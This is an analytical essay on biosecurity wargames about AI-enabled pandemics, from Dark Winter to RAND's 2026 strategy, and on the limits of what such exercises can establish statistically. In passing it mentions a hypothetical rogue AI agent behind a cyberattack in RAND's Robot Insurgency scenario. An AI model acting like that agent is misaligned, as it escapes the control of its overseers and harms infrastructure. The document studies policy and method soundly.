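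The designers' next smallpox exercise suggests that they didn't need such a high rate to give participants a difficult decision. Tara O'Toole and Thomas Inglesby, two of Dark Winter's main designers, helped to organise Atlantic Storm in January 2005, with NTI among the sponsors. Its assumption sheet (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2022) assumes that each person in the first generation infects three others, and that the rate falls to 0.25 in the next generation. Relias Media's *Bioterror game finds nations reticent to share smallpox vaccine post-attack* reports that the decision was still difficult because countries were reluctant to share their vaccine. The organisers made the crisis severe by having attackers strike several cities on the same day.

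The reply doesn't hold when someone bases a decision on the toll itself. To estimate how much smallpox vaccine a country should store, Meltzer and colleagues multiplied the expected number of cases by 2,155, the median number of people vaccinated per case in past outbreaks. With three infections per case, their model gave 4,200 cases, requiring about 9 million doses. With two infections per case and a response that began 15 days later, it gave 1,548 cases, requiring about 3.3 million. An official who took the number of infections per case from a scenario designed to be dramatic could order far too much vaccine, or vaccinate people who would be safer without it, since the vaccine occasionally causes fatal reactions.

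Vice President Dick Cheney was briefed on Dark Winter, and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld referred to it several times. The government later planned to offer vaccination to 10.5 million people in phases, a plan partly based on mock scenarios and mathematical models, according to Scientific American. Lane instead wanted to vaccinate about 40,000 emergency workers in advance and then only the contacts of actual patients. The right number of vaccinations depends on how fast smallpox really spreads, so calling the scenario's inputs fictional doesn't settle this disagreement.

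The reply is also weak when the finding results from the scenario's severity. Dark Winter's organisers concluded that a lack of vaccine severely limited the players' options. They had given the players 12 million doses, close to the real American stockpile, so the shortage was realistic, but how much it mattered depended on the transmission rate they had chosen. Although the players' decisions affected later parts of the story, Lakoff writes that no possible decision could have averted disaster. When a congressional committee later watched a video of the exercise, its chairman asked his staff how the players had finally controlled the epidemic, and was told that they had not.

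The same distinction applies to the NTI toll. A proposal to make DNA suppliers check their customers may be sensible whether the attack would kill 6 million people or 60 million. But whether it justifies a large burden on legitimate research, or should take priority over preparing for a natural pandemic, depends partly on the size of the toll and on how likely the attack is. The model doesn't estimate that likelihood.

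Organisers could show how the toll depends on the assumed effect of control measures by running their model three times, with measures that cut spread by 30%, 40% and 50%, and printing all three results. They could also show participants the lowest toll before the meeting ends and ask whether anyone would change their advice.

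## What have the exercises reported?

A scenario's writers choose the casualty figures, and the participants judge what to do. Their judgements depend heavily on the role they play and when they enter the scenario. Someone advising a president during an outbreak wants to know where the virus is, while someone investigating afterwards wants to know how to stop the next attacker. Between 2024 and 2026, exercises by FP Analytics, NTI and RAND put people in both positions, and participants in two workshops held by RAND and Helena went straight to designing safeguards.

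### Governments and agencies in a pandemic, 2024

The earliest of these exercises took place in February 2024, alongside the Munich Security Conference. FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, organised it with the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) to find ways of making the world less vulnerable to an AI-engineered pathogen. The 24 participants were senior people from governments, companies, universities, non-profit groups and international bodies. Working in pairs, they played six governments, five international bodies such as the World Health Organization (WHO), an invented coalition of health and drug companies, and another invented coalition promoting responsible use of AI.

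The scenario began in December 2025, almost two years after the exercise took place. A new respiratory disease appeared in Asia, reached Europe and Africa within weeks, and killed a fifth of the people it infected. Some scientists suspected genetic engineering. The fictional Global Vaccine Library Consortium used AI to develop a vaccine quickly, while social media campaigns claimed that AI was dangerous and couldn't be trusted. By the second move, set in July 2026, the vaccine had slowed the pandemic. An anarchist terror group then claimed responsibility, and intelligence agencies concluded that it had recruited disgruntled scientists, stolen from a high-security laboratory and used AI to make the virus.

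In the first move, the teams mostly discussed supplies and public trust. Those playing India and the Africa Centres for Disease Control looked for regional manufacturers because they were short of vaccines and respirators. The WHO and AI coalition teams worked together to publish reliable information about the vaccine. AI's part in causing the outbreak hardly affected the discussion, which would probably have been much the same for a natural disease that spread as fast.

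Once the teams learned who had made the virus, they turned to security. The team playing the UN's disarmament office started a formal investigation of the alleged use of a biological weapon, but warned that the pathogen's multinational origins would make it hard to assign responsibility. The American and European Union teams called for stronger laboratory security. The teams disagreed about regulating AI. The AI coalition said that the industry should regulate itself because it best understood how people could misuse its products, and that punitive rules could stop life-saving work. The WHO team wanted rules in place before a crisis.

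Participants took these positions while representing assigned interests, so the positions are weak evidence of what they themselves believed. A person told to speak for an AI coalition will tend to defend self-regulation whatever their own opinion. The organisers therefore asked everyone to leave their roles afterwards and discuss the real world. In that discussion, participants called screening DNA orders urgent and essential.

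The published report combines these reflections with FP Analytics' own research, and two of its proposals seem to have come at least partly from the organisers. It recommends a shared vaccine library, much like the one the scenario's writers had already included. It also says a 100-day timetable for producing vaccines came up in the first move, without saying which team proposed it. CEPI was already leading a campaign for that timetable. Both ideas may be good, but the exercise adds little independent support for them.

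### Six safeguards against misuse, 2025

A year later, NTI and the Munich Security Conference asked 14 participants how to prevent the misuse of AI in biology without losing its benefits. In the first of three moves, people fell ill in several cities in Ankovia at the same time, and early research found signs of genetic engineering. Participants discussed what biological design tools can do and which safeguards they lack. By the second move, the authorities had traced the attack to the extremist group KILL-9, whose members had apocalyptic goals and expected to survive on a rural compound with its own supplies. AI was also speeding up work on a vaccine. Participants judged six safeguards in the last move.

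The participants broadly agreed that AI was lowering the scientific barriers to biological weapons. They thought that in early 2025 only technically sophisticated groups could use design tools to make something like the scenario's virus, but that less skilled groups might soon be able to. They also worried about how several developments might combine, and imagined a near future in which a person describes a goal to a language model, and AI systems and automated laboratories carry out the research with very little supervision.

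Severance and colleagues report both this view and the objection that an attacker would still need materials and tacit knowledge, and don't choose between them. The two don't necessarily conflict, because designing a pathogen and producing it require different things. The disagreement is mainly about automation. If automated laboratories become good enough to replace practical skill, the need for tacit knowledge will protect people less than it does now. But an attacker would then have to own or hire such a laboratory, and a company that hires one out could check its customers.

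Participants also considered whether AI would help attackers or defenders more. One argued that it would mostly help non-state groups attack, because they lack expertise, and mostly help states defend themselves, through better surveillance and faster vaccines. This argument depends on governments paying for those defences. Otherwise, the number of potential attackers would grow with nothing to offset it.

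The group also worried that attackers could use AI to get past DNA order screening. It saw opportunities for checks on equipment, laboratory access and other supplies as well, so attackers would have to evade more than one check.

The participants wanted safeguards aimed at the most critical steps and at particular kinds of attacker, because broad restrictions could hinder science and still miss the main risks. One participant suggested learning from how financial regulators track cryptocurrency. Severance and colleagues also describe how the group judged each safeguard.

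| Safeguard | How it would work | What participants thought |
|---|---|---|
| Managed access | Users of a design tool show who they are and why they need it, with stricter checks for riskier tools | Most promising: moderately to highly effective, feasible, and unlikely to hold back science if done properly |
| Incentives | Governments and funders reward good safeguards with money or faster approvals | Supported, especially within individual countries |
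| Built-in screening | A design tool checks its own results and refuses or flags dangerous ones | Medium to high effectiveness and medium feasibility, but immature |
| Codes of conduct | Researchers agree on voluntary standards | Easy to introduce, but doubtful against determined attackers |
| Punitive measures | Governments prosecute offenders or impose sanctions | Sharply divided, with doubts about international enforcement |
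| Controls on training data | Developers need permission to train models on sensitive biological data | Least support: low feasibility, disputed effectiveness and possible harm to science |

Severance and colleagues identify the most and least popular safeguards but don't rank the other four. The ratings are verbal and don't cover every criterion for every safeguard, so treating them as scores would overstate their precision.

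Managed access was popular partly because it might satisfy academics who value openness. Participants reasoned that researchers share tools openly to make them easy to obtain, check and maintain, and that a managed system could provide the same benefits. They also wanted the system to be fair to scientists from poorer countries and to have transparent rules.

The scenario shows a weakness of managed access. If a design tool's owner had checked only the users' qualifications and company name, KILL-9's trained scientists and fake start-up might have passed. The organisers' definition includes reviewing project documents for the riskiest tools. These documents would be harder to fake, but reviewing them would take more staff and delay legitimate users. Managed access also can't restrict copies of a tool that people have already downloaded.

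Participants gave controls on training data a poor rating, but they seem to have rejected a much broader measure than the one the organisers had defined. The organisers' definition covered data that wasn't yet public or that researchers would produce in future. Participants considered the safeguard unworkable mainly because so much biological data is already public, and Severance and colleagues note that the group hardly discussed private or future data. The rating is therefore weak evidence of whether a narrow control on new data would work.

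Incentives would mostly affect legitimate developers. For example, participants suggested that funding agencies could refuse grants to researchers who ignore biosecurity standards. A group like KILL-9 would not apply for these grants, but it might find fewer unprotected tools to use if more developers followed the standards.

The participants wanted an international forum where specialists could assess threats and discuss which AI capabilities should trigger immediate action. They thought existing bodies lacked the expertise and speed for this, but preferred not to create a new formal regime.

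Severance and colleagues make four recommendations of their own. Governments, industry and philanthropists should fund research on safeguards. Countries should set up institutes for AI safety and security that also work on biological risks and test what companies propose. International partners should share good practice through a global platform. Scientists and security agencies should use AI to detect outbreaks, develop vaccines and find attackers.

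The proposal for a global platform follows closely from the discussion, though the report's example is a forum that NTI itself established. The proposal for national institutes is harder to trace to the discussion, because participants wanted experts to keep reassessing the risks, which an institute could do, but the report doesn't describe anyone asking for one. The research programme includes managed access and built-in screening but doesn't mention controls on training data, which is consistent with the group's ratings.

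### Advising a president: RAND's Viral Uplift scenario

RAND asked how the US government should prepare for and respond to a crisis involving advanced AI. In its ten Viral Uplift exercises, the crisis began when an AI-generated virus was accidentally released, and a race for similar weapons followed.

According to Smith and colleagues, the scenarios in this series are set 12 to 18 months in the future, and participants assume that technology and world politics have otherwise changed little. In the committee version, the participants' fictional staff presents possible courses of action. In the second stage, the crisis usually gets worse, though sometimes it takes an unexpected direction instead.

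RAND repeats each scenario with different people, whereas the Munich exercises were single sessions. It ran its information-warfare exercise six times between January and June 1995, revising it along the way. Smith and colleagues also made small changes between the four runs of their Robot Insurgency scenario. Revising between runs lets organisers fix a confusing briefing or sharpen a question, but if two groups then give different advice, the organisers can't be sure whether the people or the changes caused it.

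After the sessions, RAND's analysts look for "key issues", the judgements on which participants' advice depended. One in the Robot Insurgency scenario was who had carried out the cyberattack. Participants who thought China was behind it considered it an act of war and wanted to prepare for a Chinese move elsewhere. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, participants thought the United States would need China's help to contain it. They couldn't do both, so they first wanted to know who had done it.

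Shenk and colleagues found four issues in the Viral Uplift exercises. Participants had to judge whether AI was a "force multiplier" or a "game changer" for biological threats. They also had to decide whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people likely to misuse them, what would deter an enemy or justify escalating a conflict, and how to weigh security against scientific and commercial progress.

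The first of these judgements affects most of the others. If AI mainly makes capable groups more effective, a government can put more effort into the methods it already uses against them, such as intelligence work. If AI lets people build weapons they could never have built before, there may be too many potential attackers to watch, and restrictions on the models become more attractive. But those restrictions also affect scientists and companies, and do little about a model that an adversary already has.

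Escalation was an issue partly because rival states in the story start trying to obtain AI-enabled weapons, and a president may then have to decide whether to threaten them, and with what. This question never came up in the NTI scenario because its attackers had already released the virus and its participants were designing safeguards, not responding to a hostile government.

A result of this kind can be useful even if participants never agree. It can show officials that people who recommend different policies may be disagreeing about a fact, such as how much an AI model helps a beginner, which researchers can then try to measure. A count of how many participants favoured each policy would not reveal the source of the disagreement.

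Shenk and colleagues report that better biological surveillance and early warning came first among the capabilities participants wanted. Participants also wanted to monitor the spread of AI-enabled weapons and to strengthen intelligence and counterintelligence. The report proposes playbooks for using these capabilities to deal with the four key issues.

Participants enter the scenario during an outbreak, when it is too late to prevent it. Surveillance helps whether the next outbreak comes from an accident, an attack or nature. In the Robot Insurgency exercises, participants used "no-regret" to describe options that made sense whoever was responsible. The high priority for surveillance may therefore reflect its usefulness under uncertainty, and not necessarily a belief that prevention was hopeless.

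Some results varied between groups. Participants discussed attribution in all four Robot Insurgency runs, but the public's reaction in only two. Smith and colleagues describe their list of capabilities as incomplete because it contains only what participants raised, and they plan to study more runs before judging which policies are best. The ten Viral Uplift runs provide more evidence, but their main results are still questions to settle and capabilities to consider.

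### From proposals to plans, 2026

RAND and Helena started from safeguards. At their first workshop, on 14 and 15 January 2026, teams worked on different sources of risk, including the capabilities of AI models, weak supply chains and infrastructure, and gaps in governance. According to Attal-Juncqua and colleagues, participants also identified each safeguard's dependencies, possible failures and trade-offs, and who would be responsible for what.

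This differs from the NTI exercise, where the organisers supplied the options and the whole group judged them. Teams that invent their own measures can produce ideas the organisers never considered. But when each team works separately, a proposal in the final report may have the support of only a few people. The measures are also harder to compare, because each team may be strict or generous in judging its own work.

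At the second workshop, on 7 May 2026, RAND and Helena asked 15 experts to assess the January measures and turn them into implementation plans. Each plan had to cover the required resources, the people and organisations involved, the intended outcomes, the likely obstacles and how to measure success.

One invented example is a proposal that DNA suppliers share warnings about suspicious customers. An implementation plan might specify which organisation would receive the warnings, who would fund it, and which law would have to change before competitors could exchange customers' names. It might also include a measure of success, such as how quickly a warning reaches the other suppliers. Working out these details can reveal that no organisation is clearly responsible for carrying out a popular idea.

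The May participants were experts in policy on biosecurity, health security, AI, national security and foreign affairs, so they were well suited to finding legal and political obstacles. The January workshop had included AI researchers and biotechnology leaders, who would be better at noticing if a change that made a measure easier to adopt also made it less effective. A third meeting could bring some of them back to check the finished plans.

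### Did the workshops shape RAND's strategy?

On 18 August 2026, RAND (2026) announced a strategy against AI-enabled biological attacks. It contains nine measures:

- three limit access to dangerous information and AI tools, and include managed access and safeguards for open-source models
- one expands the screening of biological products and the people who buy them
- three aim to deter attackers through early warning, attribution and a rapid response to outbreaks
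- two detect misuse by monitoring how people use AI models and by sharing warning signs between companies, agencies and governments.

Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* summarises how RAND researchers developed the strategy. They considered what different kinds of attacker could do at each step before an attack, then examined where each measure would slow them down. They concluded that a person with few resources might fail if they can't obtain information or materials. States and well-funded groups may be able to get around such limits, so defenders have to convince them that the downsides of an attack would be too great or the gains too small.

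The strategy also relies on combining weak signals. A person who deals with several AI companies and suppliers may look harmless to each of them, and only someone who sees all the reports will notice a pattern. The two warnings that reach Maravel's health ministry in the scenario card are a small example of such signals. RAND argues that no single company, agency or country can build the necessary system alone.

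It isn't clear how much of this came from the workshops, which RAND's announcement doesn't mention. Four of the six authors it names, including the lead author, Steph Guerra, also wrote the account of the January workshop, so some of the ideas probably carried over. But these researchers could have had those ideas before the workshop.

RAND could settle this by publishing a table that shows which January team, if any, each of the nine measures came from and how the May participants changed it. The table should also list the proposals RAND left out and its reasons, which would especially help readers judge whether the workshops changed the researchers' minds or mainly supported what they already believed.

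### Where the results agree and conflict

| Exercise | What the organisers assumed about AI | What they left open | What came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP Analytics and CEPI, February 2024: 24 people | AI helped a terror group make a virus and helped others develop a vaccine | How much AI added to the skills of the group's scientists | Responses in role, reflections afterwards and organisers' recommendations |
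| NTI and Munich Security Conference, February 2025 (Severance and colleagues): 14 people | Design tools helped a skilled, well-funded group engineer a virus, and AI sped up vaccine work | How the group would have fared without AI, and which safeguards to adopt | Opinions on six safeguards, six findings and the authors' four recommendations |
| RAND's Viral Uplift, published April 2026 (Shenk and colleagues): 119 people in ten groups | An AI model generated a virus that caused a pandemic, and others could seek similar weapons | Whether AI changes the threat fundamentally, and how the United States should respond | Four key issues, desired capabilities and proposed playbooks |
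| RAND and Helena, January 2026 (Attal-Juncqua and colleagues): 22 people | AI is becoming more capable, accessible and common in biological work | Which measures would reduce the risk | A set of measures with preliminary roadmaps |
| RAND and Helena, May 2026 (RAND): 15 people | AI creates new opportunities to misuse biology | How to put the January measures into practice | Implementation plans |

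The premise of all three scenarios is that AI helped to make the virus, so participants could not find that AI made no difference, which was a possible finding for the attackers' groups in the violet-teaming pilot.

The clearest point of agreement across the exercises is the need for several kinds of protection. Participants in both Munich exercises wanted checks where a digital design becomes a physical product, and RAND's strategy includes such a check. Early detection appears in the Viral Uplift priorities, the NTI authors' recommendations and RAND's strategy. The European Union and Chinese teams in the 2024 simulation said regulation wouldn't be enough without surveillance and response.

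Participants in both Munich exercises were also dissatisfied with the Biological Weapons Convention, but for different reasons. In 2024, several complained that uncooperative states could easily block progress under the treaty. The NTI group was more concerned that existing institutions lacked technical expertise and couldn't adapt quickly. A panel of scientific advisers might provide the expertise, but it wouldn't stop a government from blocking a decision.

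NTI's participants gave controls on biological training data the least support, while in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, Guerra supports tiered access, which would let only legitimate scientists use the datasets most open to misuse. These positions seem to conflict but may be compatible, because Guerra connects tiered access to large new projects that would generate data for curing diseases. That is close to the future data that NTI's participants hardly discussed.

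Guerra also told Axios that AI was advancing very fast in biology but that most of the dangerous thresholds hadn't yet been crossed. Eighteen months earlier, the NTI participants had called their scenario realistic, based on then-current and expected capabilities. Both statements can be true if the NTI group was thinking mainly about a skilled and well-funded attacker. An official who compared them without asking what kind of attacker each was about could conclude that the experts had changed their minds.

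The disagreement about who should be in charge is clearer. NTI's participants, like the AI coalition in the 2024 simulation, wanted developers to take the lead. RAND says that current safeguards are fragmented, and its strategy needs companies and governments to share information. Developers could still design the safeguards for their own models, but they can't compel a DNA supplier to report a customer or a health ministry to act on the report.

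Whether deterrence works also depends on the attacker. RAND's strategy relies on it for capable groups and states, but the NTI scenario gives one reason to doubt it. KILL-9 wanted to cause mass death, so the prospect of sanctions or prison would probably not have stopped it. It might have hesitated if it expected a vaccine to end the outbreak quickly. Severance and colleagues similarly suggest that faster vaccines and treatments could make biological weapons less appealing.

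Accidents get less attention than attacks. The Viral Uplift crisis begins with an accidental release, and checks on users may not prevent an accident by a legitimate laboratory that passes them. Deterrence doesn't help either, because nobody intended the release. FP Analytics recommends better laboratory safety standards, which address this directly. The six safeguards in the NTI exercise concern misuse. RAND's strategy concerns attacks, although its early warning and rapid response measures would also help after an accident.

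## What can the results establish, and what can they not?

After an exercise using the Maravel scenario, the organisers might want to make any of five claims in their after-action report:

1. Nobody in Maravel's government is responsible for comparing warnings from AI companies with warnings from DNA suppliers.
2. A small group could plan a biological attack with AI without either company seeing enough to stop it.
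3. Such a group is likely to succeed within the next few years.
4. AI makes such an attack more likely.
5. Requiring DNA suppliers to report refused orders would prevent it.

A workshop gives stronger support to claims about the rules of participants' own institutions than to claims about how often AI-enabled attacks succeed. Participants know the rules from daily work, and other people can check what they say about them, but nobody has comparable experience of how often such attacks succeed. Support is weaker still for claims about the effect of AI or of a safeguard, because each compares two rates of attack that nobody has observed.

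### A gap in authority or procedure exists

Workshops are good for finding missing rules and plans. In the European exercises on AI and cyberattacks, the officials had no agreed threshold for declaring a national crisis. Shamir and colleagues report that the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. National agencies also had no baseline assessment of how exposed their infrastructure was, so they couldn't decide what to protect first. Both gaps existed outside the exercises, so they would matter even if the scenario, with its fictional AI model, was unrealistic.

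A group may also report a gap that doesn't exist, because nobody present knows about the relevant plan. Smith and colleagues describe how participants in the Robot Insurgency exercises didn't know which infrastructure to disconnect first, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. The government may have had a more detailed list that the participants hadn't seen, especially those in the group made up mostly of junior analysts. If senior officials haven't heard of an existing plan, that is also a problem, but the remedy is to brief them rather than write a new plan.

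Organisers can usually find out whether the gap is real by asking the responsible agency or having a lawyer read the law. It doesn't much matter how many participants noticed it, because one is enough to prompt the check.

### A threat path is conceivable

One coherent example shows that a threat is conceivable, so a small group and an invented story can be enough. In the violet-teaming pilot, for example, the attacker groups thought of flooding a surveillance system with false alarms. The system's designers can now test for that weakness, whether or not anyone is likely to exploit it.

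"Conceivable" here means only that the participants saw no fatal objection. A virologist can reject an unrealistic biological step and a banker can reject an unrealistic payment, but there may be nobody qualified to judge how the two fit together. Participants also can't check technical steps that the organisers left out for safety. A group's failure to think of a way to attack is very weak evidence that none exists.

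Threats are easy to imagine. Ten workshops could come up with a hundred, but a government with a limited budget would still need to know which ones to prepare for.

### The threat is likely

Reports on these exercises often use the word "plausible", which can mean either "possible" or "fairly likely". Several participants in the NTI exercise compared its scenario to other high-consequence events that security professionals take seriously despite their assumed low probability. The web summary of the report by Severance and colleagues calls such misuse of AI "a plausible near-term risk" but does not mention the low probability. A reader who sees only the summary could easily think the participants expected an attack soon.

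Detailed stories also distort people's sense of probability. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, gave 142 students a description of Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about social justice as a student. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. The second answer can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it. Adding a condition can never make an event more probable:

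P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Judging a combination of events more probable than one of those events alone is called the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman also found that professional expertise didn't prevent this error. They asked 103 hospital doctors to rank the symptoms a patient might have by probability, and on average 91% ranked an unusual symptom together with a typical one as more probable than the unusual symptom alone.

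Their experiment with forecasters is even closer to what happens in a workshop. In July 1982, they questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that this would happen and that Russia would also invade Poland. The geometric means of their estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The more detailed event was rated more than three times as likely, although it was only one way relations could break down. Similarly, students gave a 2.2% chance to a flood in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, but 3.1% to a flood of that size caused by a Californian earthquake.

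Adding a motive has the same effect. Students read about a convicted smuggler under police investigation and ranked the police's possible conclusions by likelihood. When one option was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it above the option that he was a drug addict. The share was 50% when the option also said he did it to stop the employee talking to the police.

The NTI scenario contains many explanations like this, including KILL-9's apocalyptic beliefs, rural compound and fake start-up. NTI also commissioned videos for the exercise. These details make the story easier to follow and discuss, but each one makes that exact story less probable. The participants might have given a lower estimate if the organisers had asked only about the chance of a deliberate pandemic within two years.

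Other psychologists have argued that part of the Linda result comes from how people understand the word "probable" in conversation. People also make the mistake much less often when asked for counts, such as how many people out of 100 fit each description. But the wording can't be the whole explanation. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, which didn't show participants the word "probability", 125 students bet real money on sequences of dice rolls. Sixty-five per cent chose a sequence that could win only if a shorter one they had rejected also won.

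People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge a detailed story more likely than a less detailed version of it. Statistical training helped people avoid this error when they could compare the two versions directly. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error on one version of the Linda problem. Workshop participants usually see only the detailed story, so they can't make that comparison.

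Tversky and Kahneman thought that scenarios could stimulate the imagination and establish that an outcome was feasible. They considered it "highly misleading" to use them as the main way of estimating probabilities, partly because people underestimate how many ways a plan can fail. Suppose an attack has five steps, and each has a 70% chance of succeeding if the previous ones have succeeded. The chance that all five succeed is:

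0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.168, or about 17%

If a plan has five independent steps, each with a 70% chance of success, a participant could correctly think that every step would probably work, and the plan would still fail about five times in six. Each step would need to succeed about 87% of the time for the plan to have an even chance. Small errors in the estimate for each step also compound. If the true figure is 60%, the plan's chance of success is 8%, and if it is 80%, the chance is 33%.

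The 17% chance of success applies to one group that has already decided to try one particular plan, so it doesn't show that the overall danger is small. If ten such groups tried independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 84%. The likelihood of an attack therefore depends heavily on how many groups try, which intelligence services can estimate better than workshop participants can.

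### AI makes the threat more likely

The claim that AI helps attackers compares the chance of an attack with AI to the chance without it. When a workshop's organisers assume that AI helped the attackers and that the attack succeeded, participants don't observe either chance. Treating their discussion as evidence for the claim would be circular.

The NTI report comes close to presenting a premise of its scenario as a finding. According to Severance and colleagues, participants observed that the exercise "demonstrated" that AI tools offer technically feasible ways to engineer a pandemic pathogen. But the organisers had written this into the story, and in the second move the fictional investigators confirmed it. The participants may have had good reasons for thinking that AI could help a group do this. In that case their expertise is the evidence, and they could have given the same opinion in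 a questionnaire without a scenario.

The Viral Uplift exercises run by Shenk and colleagues have the same problem, because no event in the story could show whether AI was a "game changer".

A workshop result is informative only if it would probably have been different had the facts been different. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that AI helps attackers substantially. Suppose also that 95% of groups would call a certain scenario plausible if AI does help, and 90% still would if it doesn't, because the story is well written. Hearing that a group found the scenario plausible should then raise the reader's estimate only to 51%.

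Suppose that groups playing attackers can choose whether to acquire an AI tool, and that 80% acquire it if AI helps and 30% do if it doesn't. A reader who starts with a 50% estimate that AI helps should raise it to 73% if one group acquires the tool, or lower it to 22% if the group refuses. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why it matters that groups can refuse the tool.

The attackers' groups in the pilot by CSET and Texas A&M had this freedom, and Batalis and colleagues report that the groups found the AI capabilities a hindrance. This doesn't contradict the NTI participants, who were discussing different tools, but it is a better kind of evidence because the groups could have found the capabilities either helpful or unhelpful.

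The pilot may have been biased in the opposite direction. Participants judged capabilities they had proposed themselves, so some may have been slow to see how an attacker could benefit. An organiser could test this by having each group attack a capability another group had proposed.

Even when participants choose freely, their choices show only what they believe would help them. Researchers need an uplift trial to find out whether those choices would actually help. One example is the pilot in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), in which the control group had only the internet.

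### A particular safeguard would work

Participants can be good judges of whether an organisation could operate a safeguard. They can say who would pay for it, which law it would need and whether customers would accept it. They can also find conditions in which it would fail, which is easier than showing that it would work.

The European exercises included a useful test of this kind. In the first stage, criminals misused an AI model from a government-backed company, so the government could put pressure on the company. In the second, an equally capable open-weight model appeared, which anyone could download and run, and the government lost the influence it had been relying on. Participants could see that a safeguard operated only by the first company had a serious weakness, even without knowing how often criminals would switch to the new model.

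Judging whether a safeguard would prevent attacks requires knowing how many attackers it would catch, how many innocent people it would flag, and what the attackers would do next. Suppose a DNA supplier has 100,000 customers, one of whom is planning an attack. A check with a 90% chance of identifying the attacker wrongly flags 1% of legitimate customers. The supplier would have to investigate about 1,000 innocent customers, and there would still be a 10% chance that the check had missed the attacker.

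Whether this check counts as effective depends on how well the supplier can investigate so many people. If the false alarm rate were 0.01%, the supplier would have only about ten innocent customers to investigate, and the check would look much more practical. A group can call a safeguard "moderately to highly effective" without estimating either rate.

Attackers can also change their plans once they learn about a safeguard. A workshop can explore this by letting the group playing attackers respond to each proposed safeguard, which may reveal an obvious way around it. But if the group finds none in an hour, real attackers with months to prepare still might. NTI's participants warned that hasty measures could create a false sense of security, and so could a workshop report that overstates its findings.

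### What small numbers allow

The 119 people who took part in the ten Viral Uplift exercises did not form 119 independent opinions, because people in the same group hear the same facilitator, respond to the same confident speaker and persuade one another. The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures how similar answers are within groups. It is zero if people in the same group are no more alike than people in different groups, and one if everyone in a group gives the same answer.

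With groups of equal size, the number of independent people who would provide the same amount of information is:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of participants and m is the number in each group. With 119 people in ten groups, m is 11.9. If ρ is 0.3, the effective number is 119 / 4.27, or about 28. The table shows how much the result depends on ρ. The last column gives the 95% margin of error if half of the participants supported a proposal.

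| Correlation within groups (ρ) | Effective number of people | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 119 | ±9 percentage points |
| 0.1 | 57 | ±13 |
| 0.3 | 28 | ±19 |
| 0.5 | 18 | ±23 |
| 1 | 10 | ±31 |

The value of 0.3 for ρ is only an illustration. Organisers could estimate the real value by recording every participant's answer in several groups. They can't estimate it from a single group, as in the NTI exercise, because they have no other group to compare it with. If ρ was also 0.3 in that exercise, the 14 participants provided about as much information as three independent people.

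Adding groups helps much more than enlarging them. With the same correlation, dividing 120 people into 20 groups of six would raise the effective number to 48. Ten groups of 24 would need twice as many people and have an effective number of about 30.

Repeated runs raise a similar problem. Suppose that no group in ten runs proposes telling the public about the threat. It is tempting to conclude that officials would almost never do so. But if the true rate were 26%, the chance of seeing no such proposal in ten runs would be:

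0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05

If none of ten groups does something, the true rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. If all ten do it, the true rate could be as low as 74%. In the four Robot Insurgency exercises, two groups discussed how the public would react. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 7% to 93%, so we can learn almost nothing from four runs about how common such discussions would be.

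Even these calculations are too optimistic, because they assume that the organisers chose participants at random from everyone who might face such a decision, and none of them did. A thousand invited experts could all share the same mistaken assumption, and no formula based on the number of participants would reveal it.

### The case for wargames as research

Researchers who defend wargames don't usually claim that the exercises predict the future. Girven describes the aim of RAND's series as "not prediction but preparedness". By this standard, an exercise succeeds if it helps officials discover that they lack a plan they need, even if the crisis in the scenario never happens.

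Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022) make a stronger case for games in *Wargaming for International Relations research*. They argue that games let researchers study decisions about rare events, for which other evidence is hard to find. They also emphasise ecological validity, which means that a study's conditions resemble the real situation it is meant to study. An official answering a survey can say what the president should do, but in a real crisis the official would have to argue with colleagues who had different information and interests.

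Treating the group as the unit of study addresses part of the small-sample problem well. Group influence gets in the way when researchers want to know what individuals think, but it is part of what they are studying when they want to know how a committee decides. Ten runs then provide ten observations of the right unit, a committee, though ten is still a small sample.

Workshop results are most informative about behavior when participants resemble the people they play. A biologist playing a terrorist provides little evidence of how terrorists behave. Even a realistic discussion cannot show whether a laboratory method would work.

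Professional wargamers have also criticised their own methods. Rubel, who chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, wrote in *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (2006) that games can produce both valid knowledge and "valid-looking garbage". He thought that users could learn to tell the difference, but that gaming had to become a profession before its results deserved the confidence people already placed in them. *Wargame Pathologies*, from the research organisation CNA, grew out of discussions with that department and examines how each part of a game can go wrong.

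*Wargaming as a Methodology* (Schechter, Schneider and Shaffer, 2021) observes that the "guild-like communities" around wargames have often resisted advances in social science. It favours experimental games, in which researchers change one feature of the scenario and compare how groups respond. An article in Small Wars Journal suggests that more rigorous methods might eventually let wargamers make useful predictions. This may be possible for battles, where armies can later compare the predictions with exercises or real fighting. It is much harder for AI-enabled pandemics, because there are no outcomes to check the predictions against.

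### Remedies and their costs

The easiest improvement is to ask participants for private ratings before they talk and again at the end. The first round takes perhaps ten minutes. Organisers should ask for numbers, such as how many of 100 similar groups would succeed, because "plausible" means different things to different people. But some participants will be guessing about subjects outside their field, and a number can make a guess look more precise than it is.

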